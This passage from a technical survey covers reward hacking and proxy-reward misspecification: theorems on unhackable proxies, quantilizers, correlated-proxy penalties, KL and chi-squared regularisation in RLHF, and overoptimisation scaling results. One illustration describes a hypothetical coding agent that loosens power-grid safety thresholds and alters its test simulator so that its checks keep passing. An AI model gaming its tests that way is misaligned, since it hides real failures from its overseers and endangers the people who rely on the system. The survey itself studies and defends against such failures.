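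These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests.

### Proxies that never reverse a preference

The size of the error might not matter if the proxy still ranked policies correctly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if they rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. A tie under one of the rewards does not count. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

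With an unhackable proxy, a policy with a strictly higher proxy return than the baseline cannot have a lower true return. But low proxy regret does not guarantee low true regret. In one published example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If each policy is a fixed choice of rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen then has a proxy regret of 0 and a true regret of 1.

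The two rewards can rank policies in opposite orders once the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, and only 60% of the time, is worth 0.6 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them rates every policy the same. The proof relies on return being linear in occupancy. If two linear functions slope in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds for only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because those sets also contain open sets.

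An unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward can exist when the set of policies is finite. Theorem 2 stated that one exists for any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in occupancy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. A set of two policies shows why the condition is necessary. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy can only match that ranking, reverse it or tie the two policies, which makes the proxy equivalent, hackable or constant on the set, respectively. The original proof works once the condition is added.

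Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that unhackability is a strict requirement, and a proxy that fails it is not necessarily dangerous. In the bandit, a proxy that gives a and b a reward of 1 and c a reward of 0 is hackable. It gives "always a" a higher return than a policy that plays b 99.5% of the time and c otherwise, although the second policy has the higher true return, 1.49. But a learner that optimises this proxy perfectly plays only a and b, so its true regret is at most 1. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward. Under that definition, hacking occurs only if the proxy's optimal policy has a lower true return than a reference policy.

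### When nothing is known about the error

Everitt and colleagues study an agent that observes a reward in each state and knows that some of these rewards may be wrong, but not which ones. The true and observed rewards all lie between 0 and 1. If the true reward function could be anything in that range and could be corrupted in any way, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy (Theorem 11).

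The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where the true reward of every state is 1 minus its original value and the corruption makes the agent observe the same rewards. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. If it earns a true reward of 80 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other.

The mirror argument also applies to the baseline guarantee. A policy that beats the baseline by 10 points in one world loses to it by 10 in the mirror world, so no policy is certain to improve on the baseline under the true reward. The designer can still guarantee no loss by keeping the baseline, but no policy offers a comparable guarantee for regret.

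Milder assumptions do not necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds in which only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward. In this class, an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt (Theorem 16), so the regret is 0.99 for 100 such states. A Bayesian agent that tries to infer the true reward does equally badly for almost any prior beliefs. Whichever state it prefers, there is a world with the same observations in which that state is the worst and another is the best, and this requires corrupting only two states. UCRL2 meets the conditions of its regret bound in these worlds, so its average regret in observed reward would still go to zero.

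An agent can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state while in a different one. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is good. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can observe the reward of every state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. Then it can learn the true reward in finite expected time (Theorem 19), using a majority vote among the observations in the second case. It can then run UCRL2 on the true reward and achieve sublinear true regret.

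The vote works because the corruption depends on where the agent is, as with a faulty sensor. It would not correct a mistake that is the same everywhere, such as a supervisor's overrating of showering no matter where the robot asks. Everitt and colleagues say that errors in human judgement probably need different assumptions, and a designer's misspecified proxy is usually an error in human judgement.

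Another approach is quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the good options instead of taking the best one. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward meets a threshold, and stays there. With 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968. If rewards are spread evenly enough, at least 32 states meet it, so the chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3.2%, and the average regret is at most 0.06 (Theorem 23). With 100 corrupt states, the regret bound rises to 0.53.

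This result depends on the limit on how bad a state can be. If the single corrupt state were worth −100 instead of 0, a 3.2% chance of picking it would reduce the average by about 3.2 points, and no other state is worth more than 1.

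## Can staying close to a baseline certify a gain in the true reward?

A learner that can bring about almost any outcome needs a proxy reward that is accurate for almost all of them. A designer can try to build such a proxy, or can accept a flawed one and keep the new policy close to the baseline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* contains a theorem about each approach.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

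In the model that Marklund and colleagues use there, an outcome is a complete record of what happens, and its true reward lies between −1 and 1. The designer fixes the proxy before knowing which outcomes will be within reach. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest proxy return. Theorem 1 limits from below how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must carry if the result is to be acceptable:

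bits ≥ (1/p) · [ v · log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)) ]

Here v is the lowest acceptable average true reward. The number u is slightly above what a capable agent would achieve while pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. The number p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome.

To see where the factor 1/p comes from, suppose that outcomes are divided into a million groups and the agent will be able to reach only one of them. The agent picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know in advance which group it will be, the proxy must rank an acceptable outcome highest in most groups, and the designer has to supply the information for each of those groups.

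Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy rewards few power outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. A designer who foresees this can rule it out, but there may be far too many such failures to anticipate. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of times as much.

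Those figures are guesses, and the bound is very sensitive to them. With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than a typical photo file.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad would learn nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped into cells and all outcomes in a cell have the same reward. In this version, p refers to reaching a cell. They argue that p would still be tiny, but they assume a deterministic world in which either every outcome in a cell is within reach or none is. If instead a cell contains a million outcomes, each independently within reach with probability one in a million, the chance of reaching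 the cell is 63%, and the bound in the example drops from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. Real environments presumably lie between these extremes.

Both versions also assume that what the environment allows is unrelated to what people want. This is doubtful because people have shaped the world to suit themselves.

### A little optimisation

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that optimises a poor proxy only slightly. The baseline is a random choice among the best policies that use no knowledge of the environment or the reward. An untrained neural network is one such policy. The agent multiplies the baseline probability of each policy by e^(λ × proxy return) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The number λ is the optimisation pressure, and λ = 0 leaves the baseline unchanged.

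The theorem states that however strict the limit on information, some proxy within it and some λ above 0 give a higher average true return than the baseline. It requires only that the baseline's policies don't all have the same true return. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. As λ rises from 0, the noise averages out, and the average true return rises at a rate proportional to the variance of true return among the baseline's policies.

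This result is weak because it shows only that a helpful proxy exists. Noise that is independent of the true reward is a milder error than the systematic one a designer makes by forgetting something. The theorem also gives no way to find the right λ. In the three-action bandit, applying the same rule to actions raises the true return from 1.099 to at most 1.116, at λ = 0.28. The return falls to 1.069, below the baseline, at λ = 0.5 and to −5.3 at λ = 1.

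### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer instead limits how much more often the agent can take any given action than the baseline does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the baseline's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from them in proportion to their baseline probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. Any harm that the proxy overlooks therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q on average, as long as the harm is never negative. If one in a million human trading strategies would crash the market, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks such a strategy at most once in 100,000 times. Everitt and colleagues'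 version chose evenly among states with a high observed reward, so it lacked this protection for behaviour that is rare under the baseline.

No policy with the same protection has a higher proxy return than a quantilizer. The unknown cost might fall on any single action, so the policy must stay within the limit of 1/q for every action. A quantilizer reaches that limit on the actions the proxy ranks highest.

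In the bandit, the overlooked cost is the 110 points by which the proxy overrates c.

| Fraction q | Probability of c | Proxy return | Average overlooked cost | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the baseline) | 0.001% | 1.100 | 0.0011 | 1.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 2.001 | 0.011 | 1.990 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 2.080 | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 2.800 | 11 | −8.2 |

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps exactly the baseline's b and c actions and gets nearly the highest possible return. When q is below about 0.0011, it does worse than the baseline, even though its proxy return keeps rising as q shrinks.

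A designer can turn this into a baseline guarantee. The true gain is at least the proxy gain minus (1/q − 1) times the baseline's average overlooked cost. For q = 0.1 that is 0.901 − 0.010 = 0.891, which is also the actual gain. But the designer has to know the average cost of 0.0011, and an estimate from 10,000 recorded actions would most likely be 0, which would seem to justify any q.

The condition that the cost is never negative matters too. Suppose the proxy overrates half of all actions by 10 points and underrates the other half by 10. The baseline's average error is 0, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could select only the overrated half, making its average error 10. The protection also weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately instead of choosing a whole plan at once. With q = 0.1, a sequence of ten steps can become ten billion times as likely as under the baseline.

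### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues instead require knowing the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the baseline policy visits. They argue that designers usually have an ordinary range of behaviour in mind and choose a proxy that works there. Outside that range, the proxy can be wrong by any amount.

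This definition excludes a proxy that is the negative of the true reward. Optimising such a proxy would be harmful, but nobody would call it reasonable. The definition includes many learned rewards. If the mean squared error of a learned reward on the baseline's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance there, the correlation is at least 1 − ε.

Under their definition, a policy is reward hacking only if its true return is lower than the baseline's, so a policy that beats the baseline does not count, no matter how large its regret is.

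Their Theorem 5.1 is a baseline guarantee under the true reward. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward under the baseline, and let G be the gain in proxy return, measured in standard deviations of the proxy reward. Then

[ J(π, R) − J(π_b, R) ] / σ ≥ (1/r) · [ G − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure μ is from the baseline's, μ_b:

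χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_b(s, a) − 1

It is 0 if the two are identical and very large if the new policy often does something the baseline rarely does.

To prove the theorem, we rescale the true reward and the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the baseline, and call the results Z and Z̃. The difference Z̃ − rZ is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the baseline, it has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Its mean under the new policy is the sum of (μ − μ_b) · (Z̃ − rZ) over all states and actions, which is at most √((1 − r²)χ²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. At most this much of the proxy gain G can be spurious, and the rest must come from rZ. Dividing by r gives the theorem.

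The earlier formula, which used total variation distance, needed a bound on the largest reward error. This one needs only the correlation, which depends on average errors, because χ² heavily penalises shifts towards behaviour that is rare under the baseline.

In the bandit, the correlation is about 0.61. For "always b", the proxy gain is 0.900, or G = 2.99 standard deviations, and χ² is 9.0. Up to 0.79 × 3.00 = 2.37 standard deviations of that gain could be spurious, which leaves 0.62. Dividing by 0.61 and multiplying by σ = 0.438 gives a certified gain of 0.44. The actual gain is 0.90. For "always c", χ² is 99,999, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most about 157 points.

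Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a training objective, the proxy return minus a penalty:

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²)

where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the baseline. A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty. The policy that maximises this objective in the bandit is not quite "always b". It also plays c about 0.11% of the time, more than a hundred times as often as the baseline, because the objective still gives some credit for c's high proxy reward. The theorem certifies a gain of 0.45 for this policy, and the actual gain is 0.79.

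### Similar actions, different results

A simpler penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each state, as the usual KL penalty for language models does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this type can guarantee a gain in the true return when actions change the state. For each penalty the result covers, they construct a process in which the penalised objective improves while the true return falls.

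Their construction has a good state with a true reward of 1 and a bad state with a true reward of −1, which the agent never leaves once it enters. The proxy swaps these two rewards. It agrees with the true reward in two other states, so the correlation is 0.5 with suitable starting probabilities. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the baseline moves from the good state to the bad one with a probability of 1% per step. A new policy raises that probability to 2%.

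The share of time in the bad state then rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. The true return falls by 0.083, and the proxy return rises by the same amount. But the average KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only about 0.0003, so a KL penalty would need a coefficient above 250 to cancel the proxy gain. The coefficient would have to be even larger with a discount factor closer to 1 and correspondingly smaller probabilities. The penalty on occupancy is 0.144, which is more than the proxy gain, so the change lowers the penalized objective.

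Insulin dosing is similar. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the baseline in each situation took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

The choice of divergence also matters. In the bandit, the KL divergence from the baseline is 5 times as large for "always c" as for "always b" (11.5 versus 2.3), while the square root of χ² is 105 times as large (316 versus 3).

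### Five test environments

Computing χ² exactly is infeasible in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network, a discriminator trained to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the baseline's. They call the resulting algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

They tested it in the traffic simulator and four other environments. In one, a policy sets lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, with a proxy that ignores the political consequences of its decisions. In another, a policy doses insulin, with a proxy that favours spending less on it. In the third, a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy gives it a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the last, they trained a language model on a small learned reward model and used a larger one in place of the true reward.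 The table gives median true returns over five training runs.

| Environment | Baseline | Proxy alone | Better of two action penalties | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
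| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not tested |

In every task, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the baseline, and adding the occupancy penalty prevented this. Training with the penalty achieved about 85% of the available improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the tomato world it even beat training on the true reward, which evidently had not found the best policy. For the language model, the two types of penalty are the same, because each prompt gets a single response and no later state follows.

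Action penalties failed in the insulin task, where both the KL and χ² versions ended below the baseline. In the pandemic task, the χ² version ended slightly below the baseline, at −12.29. Laidlaw and colleagues count the KL version as a failure there too, although its median was 0.06 above the baseline, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

For each method, these results use the penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues found gave the highest true reward. A designer without access to the true reward couldn't have chosen the penalty strength this way.

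### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a stronger guarantee from the same information. They consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy under the baseline, and they look for the policy with the highest return under the worst of them. For a given policy, the worst case has an exact formula:

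true gain / σ ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

The true reward has a part that varies with the proxy and a part that is uncorrelated with it under the baseline. The first part contributes r · G to the change in true reward. The second part could be anything, so in the worst case it falls as far as the distance from the baseline allows. Raising the proxy by G accounts for G² of that distance, which leaves χ² − G² for the fall in the second part.

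| Policy | Certified by Laidlaw and colleagues | Certified by Liu and colleagues | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | −0.43 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Always b | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Mostly b, with c 0.09% of the time | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Always c | −157 | −101 | −101 |

The new bound is so close because only two reward functions in the three-action bandit have the right mean, standard deviation and correlation. One is the true reward, and in the other a is worth 1.02, b 1.80 and c 118. These statistics therefore don't determine whether c is disastrous or extremely valuable. The policy in the third row is the max-min solution, and it plays c ninety times as often as the baseline does to guard against the second possibility.

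Liu and colleagues compared their max-min algorithm with ORPO in the same five environments, though their baseline returns differ from those of Laidlaw and colleagues. The worst-case figures are changes from the baseline, measured in standard deviations of the true reward and computed with the correlation that Liu and colleagues had chosen for training.

| Environment | Baseline's true return | ORPO's true return | Max-min's true return | ORPO's worst case | Max-min's worst case |
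|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min beat the baseline's true return in all five environments. ORPO beat max-min in three of them but fell below the baseline in the pandemic environment, which is reward hacking despite the penalty. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO trains its discriminator too little to estimate χ² well. With more discriminator training, ORPO scored −11.06 in the pandemic environment.

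The worst-case figures, however, are all below the baseline's score of 0. An exact solution to the max-min problem could never score below 0, because keeping the baseline is always an option. The trained policies are therefore not exact max-min solutions, and none has a certified gain, although all the max-min policies improved in practice.

A second version of the method did find positive values. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed features, such as speed and the distance between cars, and takes the worst case over the weights, so its guarantee holds only if the list includes every feature that matters. When the list contained only the proxy's features, its policies had a worst case of +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic. When Liu and colleagues used the features of the true reward instead, including the political cost that the pandemic proxy leaves out, the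 worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

### What the designer has to know

Both theorems take the correlation r as given. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose it. In the traffic task, the max-min policy had a lower true return than the baseline at seven of the nine values they tried. As long as the proxy return rises, assuming too low a correlation should only make the guarantee more cautious, so the failures at low values probably come from errors in estimation or training.

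The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed correlation is too high. A designer can estimate r by having people supply the true reward for a sample of the baseline's behaviour. In the bandit, a sample of 10,000 actions would probably miss c. If it does, the two rewards agree on every sampled action, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the penalty disappears. If the designer combines that estimate with the baseline's known action probabilities, Theorem 5.1 appears to certify a gain of 8.9 for "always c", which actually loses 101.

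A rare catastrophe can also lower the correlation, even to 0. If c were worth −500 instead of −100, the correlation would drop from 0.61 to 0.09, and Theorem 5.1 would no longer certify any gain for "always b", although the actual gain would still be about 0.9. If c were worth about −1,010, the correlation would be 0 and the proxy would no longer meet the definition. The baseline's true return would still be about 1.09, because it plays c so rarely, and the proxy would be just as accurate about a and b as before.

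Neither theorem can certify a policy that visits states or actions the baseline never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there and χ² is infinite. This excludes policies that could lead to unknown disasters, but also those that could discover something better. If the baseline never played b, for example, neither theorem could certify a policy that plays it. In practice, a policy trained this way can still leave the baseline's states and actions, because the discriminator only estimates χ². Liu and colleagues found that ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time in the traffic task on states and actions that the baseline did not visit. They left these out of the worst-case figures, since the true reward there could be arbitrarily low.

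A real improvement may be impossible to certify even when the correlation is known and the policy stays within the baseline's range. For every correlation r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy raises both the proxy and true returns, but their bound is never positive.

With r = 0.5, the agent has a choice between two actions in two thirds of cases. The better action has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, and the worse action has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0. In the remaining third, the agent has no choice, the true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is −1. The baseline chooses between the two actions by flipping a coin. Always taking the better action raises the true return from 0 to 0.67 and the proxy return from 0 to 0.33. But Theorem 5.1 guarantees only that the true return falls by no more than 0.49, and the tighter formula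 of Liu and colleagues reduces this limit to 0.33. The proxy ranks the actions correctly wherever the agent has a choice. The correlation is low partly because of the cases where the agent has no choice, which can't be inferred from a single correlation for the whole problem.

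## Does staying close to the starting model protect language models?

Language-model developers were penalising departures from a baseline years before Laidlaw and colleagues proved the correlated-proxy theorem. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses from a starting model, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict which response they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model while staying close to the starting model. The reward model supplies the proxy reward, and the starting model is the baseline policy.

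### The penalised objective

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which is the proxy return minus a penalty:

J(π, R̃) − β · KL(π ‖ π_b)

The KL divergence is the average of ln( π(y) / π_b(y) ) over the responses y that the new model writes. It is measured in nats and is 0 if the two models are identical. The number β is the penalty per nat. A whole response counts as one action, so each prompt is a bandit problem.

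For any prompt, the objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_b(y) · e^(R̃(y)/β) / Z

Here Z scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. This is the same reweighting as in Goldilocks' Law, with λ = 1/β.

Keeping the starting model incurs no penalty, so the best policy must do at least as well after paying its own:

J(π, R̃) ≥ J(π_b, R̃) + β · KL(π ‖ π_b)

This has the form of a baseline guarantee with no slack, but both returns are proxy returns. In the three-action bandit, the policy at β = 2 is only 0.017 nats from the baseline, but its true return is already below the baseline's.

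### What a budget permits

Suppose the designer sets a limit on the divergence. How likely can one particular output become? The cheapest way to raise its probability from p to q is to scale down all other outputs in proportion. That costs

KL = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

χ² = (q − p)² / ( p(1 − p) )

Solving for q gives the highest probability that each budget permits.

| Probability under the starting model | KL of 1 | KL of 10 | χ² of 1 | χ² of 10 |
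|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% | 90% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 46% | 0.001% | 0.003% |

A KL limit gives little protection against outputs that are rare under the starting model, because the KL needed to raise an output to a given probability grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is its starting probability. In the bandit, 1 nat is enough to play the exploit c 12% of the time and lose about 12 points, and an output 100,000 times rarer than c could still reach 5%. Under a χ² limit, the highest probability an output can reach shrinks with the square root of p, so a χ² of 1 limits the loss from c to about 0.3 points.

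The usual penalty is also an average over prompts. If a model always answers a prompt with an output that had a baseline probability of 0.00001, the penalty for that prompt is 11.5 nats. Under an average limit of 1 nat, the model could do this on 8.7% of prompts and match the baseline on the rest.

A KL limit does protect the true return if the true reward has no extreme values. If that reward follows a normal distribution under the starting model, with standard deviation σ, then no policy within K nats of that model can lose more than σ√(2K). With the bandit's σ of 0.438 and a limit of 1 nat, the formula gives a maximum loss of 0.62 points. The bandit's possible loss is instead about 12, because c lies some 230 standard deviations below the mean. The formula therefore provides a baseline guarantee only if the designer already knows that there are no rare disasters.

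### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a model moves away from its starting point. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised GPT-3 models against them. The true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score from the smaller reward models kept rising.

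They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and A and B for constants that depend on the reward model, the gains in true score followed these formulas:

best-of-N: d · (A − B · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (A − B · ln d)

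According to the first formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks, compared with about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Beyond that point, the model is worse than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve this curve. The true score depended only on how far the model had moved from the starting model, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning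 formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward.

How far a model can usefully move depends on how much preference data went into the proxy, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no method can then gain more than

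σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The first term in the minimum comes from the divergence limit. The second reflects the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the others. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to only 5.2σ. The useful budget grows from about 7 nats to about 13.

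In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, the best gain did grow roughly as √(ln M). This curve explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, though a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The theory allows for random mistakes in the comparisons but not systematic ones, so a budget based on M does not account for a preference that all the labellers share but the designer doesn't.

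### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the error takes extreme values. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail when outputs are sampled from the starting model, then a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

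Suppose the starting model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ for large t. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting model. Raising the probability of a score above 100,000 to 0.01% also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. The same gain requires less divergence when it comes from more extreme outputs. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require 50 nats.

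Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic when the new model has no more true utility than the base model. If the true reward has light tails, a tiny divergence from the base model also prevents a large loss, so the designer ends up roughly where they started, missing a gain but avoiding a misspecification catastrophe. A forum post on the same theorems, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that a heavy-tailed true reward has no such protection and could fall without limit. The post also says that capping how much more likely any action can become, as quantilizers do, still yields a gain when the error is heavy-tailed.

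If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true return grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. Without independence, this gain can vanish. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy is correct on average at every level of true quality but is noisy only for mediocre outputs. Selecting ever higher scores then selects mediocre outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores.

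Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for adversarial text, which could not cover every possible text, found an input that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting model and add only about 0.02 to the average score. But Gao and colleagues had seen true scores fall, which light-tailed, independent errors cannot explain. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors and the true reward are not independent.

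### A χ² penalty on responses

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines the KL penalty with a χ² penalty. Its method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the exact solution above to train a model straight from comparisons.

The difference is large for rare outputs. Suppose one output has a baseline probability of 0.00001 and a proxy reward 10β above all others. The KL solution raises its probability to about 18%. The combined penalty raises it to about 0.009%. (They define χ² with a factor of ½, so a budget of 1 on their scale would allow 0.45% instead of the 0.3% in the table.)

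Their main theorem is a regret bound that holds against every comparison policy π* at once. For a well-chosen β, the shortfall from π* is at most of order

V · e^(2R) · √( C · ln(|Π|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of comparisons, R is the range of the true reward, V is at least R, |Π| is the number of policies the method chooses from, and δ is the probability of failure. The coverage C is 1 plus the usual χ² divergence of π* from the starting model. If π* is the starting model, C is 1, and the regret bound becomes a baseline guarantee under the true reward, with slack that shrinks as the data grow.

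The slack can still be enormous. With a reward range of 5, the factor e^(2R) is about 22,000, and reducing the slack to 1 takes around 12 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also defines the true reward as the one that generated the comparisons, so if people consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer has the higher true reward.

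### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and makes no response more than N times as likely as before, since a response can be selected only if it appears among the N samples. A quantilizer has the same type of cap. Applying best-of-N to the three-action bandit gives a small version of the over-optimisation curve.

| N | Probability of c | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
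| 1 | 0.001% | 1.100 | 1.099 |
| 44 | 0.04% | 1.994 | 1.945 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.080 | 0.985 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.761 | −7.7 |

The true return peaks at N = 44 and drops below the baseline's at about N = 890. The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N, gives 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Other policies within 5.9 nats could play c 57% of the time, so the cap protects the designer far better than one would expect from the divergence alone.

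*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-N when the designer knows only ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's responses. It measures regret against a comparison policy with high true reward and coverage C. For any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, every method has a regret of at least ¼ · √(C · ε²) in some case. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, this lower bound is 0.25.

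Best-of-N can match this limit with the right N, but only if no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the starting model. It provably gets worse when N is too large. Huang, Block and colleagues propose an alternative that draws many responses and accepts or rejects them to imitate a χ²-penalised policy. It matches the limit under the weaker, average measure of coverage, and drawing more samples does not make it worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the alternative's did not fall.

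### A no-harm rule for choosing N

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for determining which N is safe for a particular model, which neither earlier analysis provides. The rule requires a log of prompts, each with one response from the starting model and the reward it earned.

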